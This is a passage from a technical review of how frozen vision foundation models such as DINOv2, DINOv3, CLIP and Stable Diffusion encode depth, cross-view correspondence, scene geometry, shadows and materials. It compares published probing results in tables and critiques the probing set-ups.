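Siméoni and colleagues compared newer models using a linear probe on the last layer. Perception Encoder (PE) has a core version, trained to match images with text, and a spatial version, which also learned from the segmentation model SAM 2. AM-RADIOv2.5 was trained to copy several models, including DINOv2. Franca and Web-DINO are self-supervised. Franca was trained on open datasets, and Web-DINO scales the DINO approach to 7 billion parameters using uncurated data. Errors are root-mean-square, in metres, and are larger on KITTI because its street scenes include much larger distances.

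| Model | NYU (rooms) | KITTI (streets) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7B | 0.309 | 2.346 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 0.340 | 2.918 |
| PE spatial | 0.362 | 3.082 |
| DINOv2, 1.1B | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| Franca | 0.445 | 3.140 |
| Web-DINO, 7B | 0.466 | 3.158 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| PE core | 0.590 | 4.119 |

In 2024, reaching an NYU error of 0.309 required a dense probe on DINOv2 Large. A weighted sum of DINOv3's last-layer features now reaches about the same error, though the two test set-ups differ slightly.

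Size alone doesn't explain the DINO models' advantage. Among Large models, which have about 300 million parameters, DINOv3 has an error of 0.352, DINOv2 0.394, SigLIP 2 0.484 and PE core 0.650. The models trained on captions still have the highest errors, but the gap depends on the checkpoint. A SigLIP 2 model with 400 million parameters has an error of 0.402, much lower than that of the giant SigLIP 2 and close to that of the Large DINOv2.

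With a stronger decoder, frozen features compete with specialised depth systems. Siméoni and colleagues trained such a decoder on synthetic images with DINOv3 frozen, then tested it on five datasets of real photographs. They scored depth only up to an unknown scale, which is easier than predicting metres. On NYU, the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 98.0% of pixels, against 97.9% for Depth Anything V2, which fine-tunes a DINOv2 encoder on the same kind of data. On ETH3D the figures were 97.5% and 86.5%. A decoder of this size, with this much training, can do much of the depth estimation itself, so the result mainly shows that frozen DINOv3 features lose little of the information a depth system needs.

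Apart from MuM's comparison, there are few newer results for surface normals. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) presents Vision Banana, an image generator adapted to output its answers as images. It encodes depth as colours, which a program converts back to metres. The three components of a surface normal map directly to the red, green and blue channels. Because adapting the generator changes its weights, the results are weaker evidence of what it represented beforehand.

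### How the features store depth

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, tried to distinguish two reasons a linear probe might fail to recover depth. Depth could be encoded nonlinearly within each token, or it could be spread over several tokens. They trained three probes on the same features from four layers: a linear probe, an MLP that sees one token at a time, and a dense decoder that combines tokens from across the image. The table shows the percentage of NYU pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, for Large models.

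| Model | Linear | MLP | Dense decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| iBOT | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

The scores in the last column are within about a tenth of a point of those El Banani and colleagues report for the same models. Zhou and colleagues note that MAE gains almost ten points when the decoder replaces the linear probe, while DINOv2 gains about three. They conclude that MAE spreads depth information across patches, while DINOv2 encodes it in a form that a linear probe can read.

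The conclusion depends on how the gain is measured. DINOv2 starts at 91.6% and has little room to improve, yet the decoder corrects 39% of the pixels that the linear probe gets wrong for DINOv2 and only 25% for MAE. It is better supported that MAE's features yield less accurate depth with every probe, so its poor linear score isn't only due to depth being encoded in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

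Zhou and colleagues also tested how many directions the linear probe needs. Singular value decomposition of the probe's weights ranks the directions in feature space by their influence on its output. They projected the features onto the top few directions and ran the same probe again. With features from four layers combined, each location has 4,096 numbers. For MAE, 32 directions preserve over 98% of the linear probe's score. DINOv2 needs at least 64, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its finer detail. When they removed the top directions instead, the score collapsed. This was almost inevitable, because they removed the directions the probe relied on and did not train a new one. A new probe might have found depth in the remaining directions.

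#### Which layers are best

Depth is usually easiest to read from a layer some way before the last, such as layer 8 of 12 in Sanghavi's classifier. Zhou and colleagues find that results in the 24-layer DINOv2 peak at layer 18 for surface normals, layer 21 for depth and layer 24 for labelling object categories. This order makes sense if the last layers lose some surface detail in favour of information about object categories. Siméoni and colleagues report that depth results in the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 peak around layer 32 of 40, so their own last-layer scores somewhat understate how well depth can be read from the model.

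For some models, probing only the last layer greatly understates how much depth information the features contain. *Patch-Level Kernel Alignment for Dense Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports a δ₁ of 46.4% for a linear probe on DINO's last layer, only slightly better than CLIP's 43.8%. Using four layers raises DINO's score to 72.2%, but DINOv2's only from 82.1% to 84.3%.

Unlike other studies, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, report that depth becomes steadily more predictable up to the last layer of DINOv3 Large. For each layer and each of 100 NYU images, they fitted a separate regression from all 1,024 feature channels to the depth at every token. They don't mention holding out any tokens. A full-size NYU image has only 1,200 tokens, so 1,024 channels of random numbers would already explain about 85% of the variance in depth. The rise in R² could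 therefore mean only that the channels become less redundant in later layers.

The second measure, which checks whether images with similar average features also have similar depth maps, avoids this problem. This similarity also increases in later layers. But the measure compares the layout of whole scenes, which a late layer could capture while losing local detail. The evidence for the peak near layer 32 is stronger.

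#### What a finer grid adds

A token covers a square of 14 or 16 pixels, so the features might be too coarse for the best depth estimates. In *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) get one token per pixel from a frozen model. They apply its patch embedding at every pixel and let each token attend only to tokens spaced as in the original grid, plus a shared class token. This helps considerably when matching parts of objects between photographs. It adds little for NYU depth, where the root-mean-square error falls from 0.546 to 0.539 metres and δ₁ rises from 76.9% to 77.6%, with a single random seed.

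DINOv3's development shows the same pattern. When Siméoni and colleagues computed the target similarities for Gram anchoring from images at twice the resolution, the score for labelling object categories rose from 53.6 to 55.7, while the depth error fell only from 0.285 to 0.281. Depth probably improved less because most pixels in a room belong to large, smooth surfaces. A finer grid mainly corrects the edges of objects such as lamps, which make up a small share of the pixels scored.

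### Why does self-distillation capture geometry?

Self-distillation's lead has three possible explanations: the training data, the scale of the model and the loss on individual patches.

Part of DINOv2's advantage may come from its training data. Oquab and colleagues selected images resembling the depth benchmarks, which probably helps on NYU. That selection can hardly explain why DINOv2 also leads by nine points on NAVI's objects, which played no part in it. More varied data does seem to help. When iBOT's training set grows from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k, the Large model's δ₁ on NYU rises from 85.1% to 91.1%, though the Base model gains only about one point.

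Training data can't fully explain the differences between models, however. DINO, trained on 1.3 million images, does far better than CLIP, trained on 400 million. CLIP performs equally badly whether it is trained on its original dataset or on LAION. Stable Diffusion, whose training images also come from LAION, scores 30 points higher.

Larger models don't always do better. Going from Base to Large adds 1.4 points for DINOv2 and 2.3 for MAE, but doesn't improve CLIP. Web-DINO is the clearest evidence that size alone isn't enough. It has 7 billion parameters and an NYU error of 0.466, while the Base version of DINOv2 has about 86 million parameters and an error of 0.416. Longer training doesn't always help either. Siméoni and colleagues found that their large models' patch features deteriorated after about 200,000 steps, even as classification kept improving.

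The cleanest evidence for the patch loss comes from comparing DINO and iBOT. They share an architecture, size and dataset, and differ mainly in that iBOT also predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches. iBOT scores 3.4 points higher on room depth and 3.5 points higher on room normals, but gains only about one point or less on objects. Gram anchoring, another constraint on patches, lowers DINOv3's depth error from 0.307 to 0.285 at the standard resolution. *Patch-Level Kernel Alignment for Dense Self-Supervised Learning* trains a DINOv2 model further with a patch-level objective, which raises its one-layer score from 82.6% to 83.4%. NeCo, a rival patch method, gives 82.5%.

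These gains are modest, and DINO already had most of the ability without a patch loss. MAE's weak scores show that a patch loss isn't enough on its own. The prediction target also seems to matter. MAE must reproduce pixels, including all their texture, while iBOT must match another network's features.

CLIP's failure is equally hard to attribute to captions. El Banani and colleagues suspect the training objective, but their largest improvement came from changing the network. On the same LAION data, CLIP gets 52.5% of NYU pixels right with a vision transformer and 78.1% with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Stronger image augmentation (random alterations to the training images) raises the ConvNeXt result to 82.1%, about level with Stable Diffusion. Among classifiers, however, the vision transformer beats ConvNeXt, 86.9% to 80.2%, so architecture and training goal evidently interact. Separating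 their effects would require training the same networks on the same images with each goal, which El Banani and colleagues judged prohibitively expensive.

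## Matching the same point across views

A depth map describes a scene from one camera position. If a photographer takes a second picture of a lamp from further to the right, the lamp's distance from the camera and the angle of its surfaces relative to the camera both change. A probe could predict the correct depth map for each photograph even if nothing in the model's features linked the lamp's switch in one to the same switch in the other. El Banani and colleagues therefore treat consistency across views as a separate requirement. If a model represents the surface itself, a point on it should have similar features from both positions. Their results support this separation, since across the models they tested, scores on different matching tests correlate with one another much less than scores on single-image tests do.

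### Matching by nearest neighbour

The usual test needs no trained probe. The researcher extracts a feature map from each photograph and pairs every pixel p in the first with the pixel in the second whose features are closest:

q₀ = argmin D(F₁(p), F₂(q)), where D(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

Many of these pairs are wrong, if only because some points are out of sight in the second photograph. El Banani and colleagues filter them with Lowe's ratio test, which compares the closest candidate q₀ with the second closest, q₁:

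r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁)

If the two best matches for a lamp's switch are at distances 0.10 and 0.40, r is 0.75. If the two best matches for a chair leg are at 0.10 and 0.11, r is only 0.09, because another leg matches almost as well. The filter keeps the 1,000 pairs with the highest r.

For rooms, the known depth of p gives its 3D position. Projecting that position into the second photograph shows where the match should be, and the error is the distance in pixels from there to q₀. This works less well for objects, since a point on the far side of a lamp still projects to some pixel even though the lamp hides it. For objects, the error is therefore the 3D distance between the two matched points. The reported score, recall, is the share of the kept pairs whose error is below a threshold. It measures how reliable a model's clearest matches are, so a model could score well while matching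 only a small part of the scene.

Without a trained probe, any geometry must come from the model itself. But cosine similarity compares whole feature vectors. If a token also encodes how far away the surface is, that part of the vector will differ between views, and the match may fail even though the features contain enough information to identify the point.

### Small and large changes of viewpoint

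El Banani and colleagues tested matching in rooms on 1,500 image pairs from ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos with measured depth. For objects, they paired NAVI photographs that show the same object in different surroundings, with up to 120° of rotation between the views. They took features from four layers of each network. The table gives the recall, in percent, for the layer with the best average for each model and dataset.

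| Model | Objects, 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° | Rooms, 0–15° | 15–30° | 30–60° | 60–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 | 47.1 | 36.4 | 22.4 | 8.4 |
| DeiT III | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 | 38.3 | 29.7 | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| MiDaS | 82.2 | 56.3 | 33.1 | 22.9 | 56.4 | 47.4 | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 31.0 | 8.4 |
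| SAM | 88.6 | 56.2 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 55.3 | 47.0 | 30.4 | 9.4 |
| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

Most models match objects well when the view barely changes. As the change grows, Stable Diffusion's share of correct matches falls the most, from 91.2% to 11.1%. The results include no chance level, but since even CLIP gets 10.7%, Stable Diffusion's matches at the largest view changes may be little better than arbitrary ones. About a third of DINOv2's matches are still correct there. In rooms, the models rank quite differently at small angles, with Stable Diffusion well ahead, but no model in the table reaches 15% beyond 60°.

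Views separated by the same angle can overlap more in a room than around an object. Cameras in opposite corners of a room differ by 180° and may still see much of the same furniture, whereas opposite views of an object share no surface.

Rotation within the image, without any change in 3D viewpoint, causes some of the collapse. In one of El Banani and colleagues' examples, a toy eagle is rotated this way. The same surfaces remain visible, but the matches fail, so the features depend partly on how objects are oriented in the image.

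DINOv2 matches points on objects better after layer 9 of 12 when the rotation between views is small, and better after the last layer when it is large. Below 30°, recall is 94.4% after layer 9 and 90.6% after the last layer. Beyond 90°, it is 20.5% after layer 9 and 32.0% after the last layer. The last layer is also better at matching parts of two different animals or vehicles. This suggests that the model matches points across large rotations by recognising the part, and that the earlier layer matches local appearance more exactly.

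### The right part on the wrong side

El Banani and colleagues conclude that the matches are largely semantic, meaning that the features identify what kind of part a pixel shows but not where that part belongs on the object. Their evidence comes from SPair-71k, which pairs photographs of different objects in one category and labels points such as a cat's left ear. Stable Diffusion finds 58.0% of the points on pairs with little change of viewpoint, but only 28.5% on pairs with a large change. DINOv2's rate falls less, from 62.4% to 53.3%.

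To trace the failed matches, the researchers recorded which labelled point each of Stable Diffusion's matches landed closest to. When two chairs faced different ways, the model matched chair legs to the wrong legs and seat corners to the wrong corners. Its features seemed to combine the type of part with its position in the image, as in "the chair leg on the right".

On aeroplanes, Stable Diffusion confuses the left and right tail stabilisers with each other after a large change of viewpoint. It still finds the vertical stabiliser, which looks much like the other two, so poor image quality or unusual shapes can't explain the errors. On horses, it confuses knees and hooves at every viewpoint, because a moving horse's legs keep changing places in the picture.

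#### What diffusion features add

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*. They add random noise to each real photograph several times and average the features that a diffusion model computes from the noisy versions. A predicted point counts as correct if it lies within a certain distance of the true point, set at a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. On SPair-71k, Stable Diffusion gets 59.5% of points right, against 41.4% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on the same large collection of captioned images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet gets 52.0%, against 36.7% for DINO, which was trained on the same images. The advantage therefore probably comes from how diffusion models are trained rather than from their data.

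El Banani and colleagues got only 46.4% from Stable Diffusion on the same benchmark. They used a different sample of pairs, the lowest noise step and a single noise sample, while Tang and colleagues searched for the best noise step and layer on SPair-71k itself. The 46.4% figure therefore probably understates what Stable Diffusion's features can do.

The better score doesn't refute the semantic reading, though. Tang and colleagues report that features from noisier inputs and earlier layers follow meaning, while those from cleaner inputs and later layers follow local detail, and they choose the settings separately for each kind of matching. They also average their results over all viewpoints. Their results by category are consistent with the chair errors. They report 80.8% for birds, which have only one beak and one tail, and 39.0% for chairs, although chairs also vary more in shape.

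*Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem by picking out the cases where the second photograph shows another part of the same kind, such as a second paw. These cases make up 59.6% of the labelled points in SPair-71k. Methods that match frozen features without training score around 20 percentage points lower on them, and the gap is larger when the two objects face different ways.

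The same researchers also tested whether the features show which way a whole animal faces. They compared 100 photographs of cats with generated pictures of cats in known poses and chose the pose with the closest features. This method distinguished left-facing from right-facing cats with 95.7% accuracy using Stable Diffusion features and 63.8% using DINOv2 features, where guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the features contain the overall pose, but features that combine each part with its place in the picture would be enough, because a cat facing left has its head on the left of the picture. Either way, using this information to flip or rotate the first photograph until it best fits the second, before matching points, improves the matches without any training.

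#### When position points to the wrong part

A part's position in a photograph usually indicates which part it is, because photographers tend to show animals and vehicles from familiar sides. *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026) separates position from identity. The test takes a part in one photograph, such as a left eye, and measures which of the two eyes in another photograph has more similar features. Wang then singles out the 4,587 cases in which the wrong part is on the same side of its object's bounding box as the original part.

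DINOv2 picks the correct part in 58.6% of all cases but in only 33.6% of these conflicts. DINOv3 does little better, with 64.9% and 36.1%. A score below 50% means the features systematically favour the wrong part. CLIP stays at 50% throughout, so its features don't distinguish left from right.

To isolate the information that distinguishes left from right, Wang mirrors each photograph and takes half the difference between a point's features before and after, which cancels whatever looks the same in a mirror. Using these differences, DINOv2 chooses correctly 70.7% of the time, but a rule that compares only horizontal positions within the two bounding boxes gets 70.3%. When position favours the wrong part, DINOv2's accuracy falls to 17.7%, which suggests that the differences mostly reflect position.

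DINOv2's features contain some information about which side of an object a part belongs to, beyond the part's position in the frame. When both parts are on the same side of the box, DINOv2's mirrored differences still give 70.3%, against 60.1% for the best of five position rules. But when the two conflict, position in the frame overrides the information about side.

Wang also made DINOv2's position vectors symmetric, so that the left and right halves of the picture shared the same vectors. Accuracy at choosing between left and right parts fell from 58.5% to 51.1%, which shows that this accuracy depends on those vectors. The change also cut the share of correctly matched points from 57.0% to 35.8%, so it harmed more than the model's ability to tell left from right.

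### Rebuilding a scene from several photographs

Cosine similarity may miss information that a small trained network could use. Three studies therefore try to rebuild the scene from the features, but it is unclear how much of the geometry comes from the features and how much from the rest of the set-up.

#### Feat2GS

*Feat2GS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from two to seven ordinary photographs of a scene. A two-layer MLP turns each pixel's frozen features into a 3D Gaussian, a soft coloured blob with a position, size and opacity. Training reduces the difference between the photographs and renderings of the blobs from the original cameras. The score is the quality of renderings from new viewpoints, so the test needs no measured 3D data. On a dataset with measured shapes, the rendering scores correlate with the 3D error at 0.96.

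In the geometry test, the features determine the shape and position of the blobs, while training adjusts the colours freely. On Tanks and Temples, the hardest dataset, the ten models' renderings score between 18.5 and 19.2 decibels of PSNR, a measure of similarity to the real photograph. RADIO, which was trained to copy DINOv2, CLIP and SAM, scores highest. As a control, Chen and colleagues replace the features with six numbers giving the image number, pixel coordinates and colour. The score drops to 15.3, showing that the MLP can't rebuild the scene from those numbers alone.

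CLIP comes second on Tanks and Temples with 18.9, ahead of DINOv2's 18.7. On the dataset with measured shapes, CLIP's blobs also lie closer to the true surface than DINOv2's. These results are surprising because CLIP was the weakest of the models on single-image depth and on matching.

The set-up probably explains this. The camera positions come from DUSt3R, a network trained on 3D data, and the MLP, which trains from scratch on each scene, first learns to reproduce DUSt3R's point cloud. The features therefore only have to distinguish the points well enough for a small network to put each one where DUSt3R placed it, which they can do without containing the geometry. The control is also rather weak, since the models supply a long feature vector for each pixel. Features from a network with random weights would have been a stronger control.

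DUSt3R's features beat those of MiDaS, which has the same encoder architecture. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training target. MiDaS learned to predict depth, which changes with the camera, while DUSt3R learned to predict positions in a coordinate frame shared by both views. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours DUSt3R because the MLP first learns to reproduce DUSt3R's own point cloud.

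#### Lexicon3D

Man, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the probe even more information in *Lexicon3D*. They take a known point cloud of a ScanNet room and assign each point the average of its features across the frames that show it. For the registration test, they build two partial clouds, one from frames 0–31 and one from frames 32–63, then randomly rotate and shift one. A trained transformer predicts where each cloud's points belong in the other, and a standard formula converts these predictions into a rotation and a shift.

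Recognising parts should not be enough, because matching one end of a sofa to the other would misalign the room. The table shows how often the clouds line up to within 5 centimetres. For comparison, it shows a segmentation score, which measures how well a linear probe labels the points by object category.

| Model | Learned from | Aligned within 5 cm (%) | Segmentation (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
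| Stable Video Diffusion | Video generation | 96.8 | 30.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| V-JEPA | Filling in hidden parts of videos | 90.4 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 82.1 | 62.8 |
| Swin3D | Labelled 3D rooms | 60.3 | 35.2 |
| CLIP | Captions | 18.6 | 3.4 |
| LSeg | Text labels for image regions | 4.8 | 47.5 |

LSeg labels objects well but fails almost completely at alignment, while V-JEPA does the reverse. Information about categories is therefore separable from information that identifies a particular point, and some models have much more of the second kind than a semantic interpretation of their features would suggest.

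The probe contributes to the result, since it is given the 3D points and cameras and its transformer learns to compare clouds across many rooms. But it still needs features that let it recognise the same point again, and with LSeg's features it scored only 4.8%. The test requires little tolerance to changes in viewpoint, because both clouds come from nearby stretches of one video with some overlap. Stable Diffusion's strong result here is consistent with its lead at small angles in El Banani and colleagues' tests on rooms, but it doesn't show that the model can match points across large angles.

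### Features from video models

A video shows most points from several positions, so a network trained on videos is more likely to learn to track them. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs frozen video models on clips and takes the features of four frames. A probe with four transformer blocks, which exchange information within and between frames, then predicts each frame's depth map, the camera's movement since the first frame, and a point map, which gives every pixel a 3D position in the first camera's coordinates.

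Huang and colleagues trained and tested the probe on about 11,000 videos of objects from CO3Dv2 and on larger scenes from DL3DV. The labels come from VGGT, a network built for 3D reconstruction, which was given every frame. The lower reference is DINOv2, applied to each frame separately so that any link between frames must come from the probe. The upper reference is Fast3R, which was trained on 3D data to predict point maps.

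In the table, lower is better for points and depth. The pose score runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for camera movements predicted to within 30°.

| Features | Points, objects | Depth, objects | Pose, objects | Points, scenes | Depth, scenes | Pose, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
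| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1, 14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 has lower depth errors than V-JEPA on both datasets but much higher point errors, a gap that can't be seen in a single-image depth test. WAN2.1, a video generator, comes close to Fast3R on objects and beats it on scenes, which were not in Fast3R's training data.

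Part of the performance here also comes from the probe. With DINOv2, the probe had to link the frames itself and still reached a pose score of 0.508 on objects. Halving its width left the ranking of the models unchanged but raised WAN2.1's point error on scenes by 25%. A harder problem is that video models have already mixed information between frames before the probe starts. Some of a video model's lead over DINOv2 may come from this extra processing, and some from its much larger size. Neither reference is a video network with random weights, so the results can't separate these effects from what training added.

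The models rank differently on nearest-neighbour matching. DINOv2 matches points between frames particularly well although its features give poor reconstructions, and the video generators match worse than expected from their reconstructions. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the generators' results. The noise added to a generator's input makes two views of one point look less alike. Video features may also encode how each point is moving, which can differ between frames. Features that match poorly can therefore still contain geometry that a trained probe can recover.

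### Which kinds of training help?

Training on video helps when the model can process the frames together, but results vary by model. Enlarging WAN2.1 from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters reduced its point error by 23%, though the larger version was also trained on additional high-quality data. Enlarging CogVideoX from 2 to 5 billion parameters increased its error by 2%. Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained further with 3D objectives, did better than CogVideoX on scenes but slightly worse on objects, possibly because its extra training used mostly synthetic scenes.

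More pretraining on single images has done little to fix left–right errors in matching separate photographs, as DINOv3's scores show. Training on labelled matches helps much more. In Wang's 2026 test, Zhang and colleagues' supervised system picks the correct part in 81.6% of the cases where position favours the wrong one. The system trains only a small network on top of combined frozen features from DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, so those features must contain enough information to identify the correct side.

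MARCO, a version of DINOv2 adapted for matching, gets 84.6% in the same cases. Nearly all of its gain comes from the last stage, a small trained network that refines the feature map. Before that stage, it gets 36.1%, hardly better than DINOv2. Averaging the refined map back to the original grid still gives 84.4%, so the gain doesn't come from the finer grid. Either the features already encoded the correct side in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect, or the last stage computes it from neighbouring parts of the map.

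MARCO's advantage over DINOv2 is only about half as large on a second dataset, made up of animals. MARCO picks the correct part in 91.4% of cases on SPair-71k and 72.9% on the animal dataset, while DINOv2 drops from 58.6% to 55.7%.

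## Lighting, shadow and material

Depth, orientation and correspondence all concern where surfaces are. Light and material are harder to recover from a photograph because they multiply into the same pixel. Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, give the basic equation, which goes back to Barrow and Tenenbaum:

I(x, y) = A(x, y) · S(x, y)

I is the image, A the albedo and S the shading, which here includes cast shadows. Suppose a wall has a brightness of 0.6, with a dark patch of 0.3 on it. The patch could be a shadow or a stain:

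Shadow: wall 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.8, patch 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.4

Stain: wall 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.8, patch 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.8

Infinitely many pairs of albedo and shading maps fit an image exactly. Any shading map S at least as bright as the image I gives a possible albedo map, A = I / S. An old rule of thumb assigns sharp changes in brightness to albedo and gradual ones to shading, but this would misclassify a sharp-edged shadow as a change in albedo.

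Gloss adds a third term, R, for highlights and other effects that a matte surface doesn't have: I = A · S + R. A pixel value of 0.7 may come from a highlight on a grey surface (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3) or from a pale matte surface without one (0.875 × 0.8). A highlight depends on the light, the shape of the surface and the position of the camera. Even a reference object of known shape removes only some of this ambiguity. *Shedding Light* (2026), a benchmark for generated images, estimates the direction of the light by fitting a rendered sphere. It also estimates the light's colour, but not its intensity, which can't be separated from albedo.

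Labels are also scarce. No ordinary camera can measure albedo the way a depth camera can measure the depth of a whole room at once. According to Corbi and colleagues, one dataset was made by spray-painting 20 objects grey so that only the shading remained. Larger datasets with exact albedo are computer-rendered. One dataset of real room photographs has nearly a million human judgments comparing the reflectance of pairs of points, but no albedo maps.

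### Seven questions about pairs of regions

Zhan and colleagues got around this shortage by asking yes-or-no questions about two regions, A and B, of a real photograph.

| Property | Question | Dataset | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | Do A and B lie on the same plane? | ScanNet | 1,000 |
| Perpendicular planes | Do A and B lie on perpendicular planes? | ScanNet | 1,000 |
| Material | Do A and B consist of the same material? | DMS | 1,000 |
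| Support | Does B hold A up? | NYU Depth V2 | 654 |
| Shadow | Are A and B an object and its shadow? | SOBA | 160 |
| Occlusion | Are A and B parts of one object, separated by something in front? | Separated COCO | 983 |
| Depth | Is A farther away than B on average? | NYU Depth V2 | 654 |

DMS labels every pixel with one of 46 materials, and SOBA links each object to its shadow. Each question has 400 photographs for training and 100 for validation, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" pairs. For the shadow question, a "no" pair consists of an object and another object's shadow.

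The researchers removed many borderline cases. They dropped very small regions and kept a depth pair only if one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. They counted planes as perpendicular if they met at 85° to 95°, and as not perpendicular if they met at less than 60° or more than 120°.

The probe averages the frozen features over each region, which gives two vectors, v_A and v_B. For depth and support, the order of the regions matters, so the probe receives v_A − v_B. For the other five questions, swapping the regions shouldn't change the answer, so it receives the absolute value of each entry of the difference. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, then computes

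score = w · |v_A − v_B| + b

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. On the validation photographs, Zhan and colleagues chose the best layer for each question and model, as well as the strength of regularisation. For Stable Diffusion, they also searched the noise steps from 1 to 1,000 in strides of 20.

The table gives the AUC on the test photographs (random guessing scores 50) and the best noise step for Stable Diffusion. VQGAN is an older image generator that predicts a compressed image piece by piece.

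| Property | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP | DINO | VQGAN | Best noise step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 94.5 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 | 360 |
| Perpendicular planes | 82.1 | 86.0 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 160 |
| Material | 83.5 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 20 |
| Support | 92.8 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 120 |
| Shadow | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 160 |
| Occlusion | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 180 |
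| Depth | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 | 60 |

DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion score highest on every question, but their lead over OpenCLIP on shadows is less than one point, measured on only 160 photographs and reported without error bars. Zhan and colleagues conclude that both models do well on most of the properties but less well on material and occlusion. They don't establish whether the models represent those two properties poorly or a linear classifier can't extract them.

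The material classifier may also have had too few examples. For Stable Diffusion, its AUC falls from 87.6 on the training photographs to 81.5 on the validation photographs, the largest such drop among the seven questions.

The only baseline is guessing, so the scores don't show how much pretraining contributed. Random features can also give high linear-probe scores if there are enough of them, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*

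Zhan and colleagues also used the selected features to make pixel-by-pixel predictions, with mixed results. A simple network trained on the frozen features chosen for the depth question predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 80.8% of NYU pixels, compared with 51.0% with features from an image classifier. Adding the features chosen for perpendicular planes to an existing system that predicts surface normals lowered its average error from 14.6° to 13.8°, but the share of pixels within 11.25° of the true direction fell from 63.8% to 58.1%.

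### What the probe needs to know

A high score on the shadow question is not enough to show that a model represents lighting, because a probe could pick the right shadow without any information about where the light comes from. A lamp's shadow usually starts at the lamp's base and has roughly the lamp's outline, so the probe could rely on nearness and shape alone.

Danier and colleagues' linear probe, which received plain differences between features, scored close to chance on shadows, while Zhan and colleagues' linear classifier, which received absolute differences, reached an AUC of 95.8. The two tests differ in other ways, but the absolute value probably explains much of the gap. If an object and its shadow have similar features, every absolute difference is small, and a weighted sum can detect that. The classifier may therefore mostly measure similarity, and neighbouring regions tend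 to have similar features because their tokens share a location and exchange information.

A probe that receives only the positions and outlines of the regions would show how much of the score comes from these cues. A harder test would use objects separated from their shadows, such as a ball in mid-air, with another object's shadow closer to them than their own. Choosing the correct shadow would then require some information about the direction of the light.

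The material question has a different shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, two paintings behind glass form the "yes" pair, and a painting and a curtain form the "no" pair. A probe can answer correctly by detecting whether both objects are paintings, without any information about glass. To rule this out, researchers could train the probe on some kinds of object and test it on others. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) splits objects this way to probe for colour in five frozen encoders.

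The choice of layers is weak evidence that the material score does not come only from object category. Zhou and colleagues found that the last layer of DINOv2 was best for labelling object categories, but Zhan and colleagues' material question works best at layer 23 of 40, close to the two questions about planes. Their support question works best at layer 40, which is consistent with a probe that uses information about object categories, such as the fact that papers lie on tables. Stable Diffusion's best noise step is lower for material than for the other six questions, perhaps because noise destroys fine texture before it destroys the layout of a room.

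The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Two perpendicular planes are less alike in direction than two parallel ones, but more alike than the facing walls of a corridor. A weighted sum of absolute differences is poorly suited to picking out this middle case, so the score of 82.1 for perpendicular planes may understate what DINOv2's features contain, which the dense probes for surface normals suggest is a good deal. So the gap between 95.8 for shadows and 83.5 for material doesn't show that DINOv2 represents light better than material.

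### Little direct evidence on light and albedo

None of the seven questions requires the probe to output a light direction, an albedo or surface roughness. Few studies have directly measured these quantities in the frozen features of large pretrained models, and most of the evidence is indirect.

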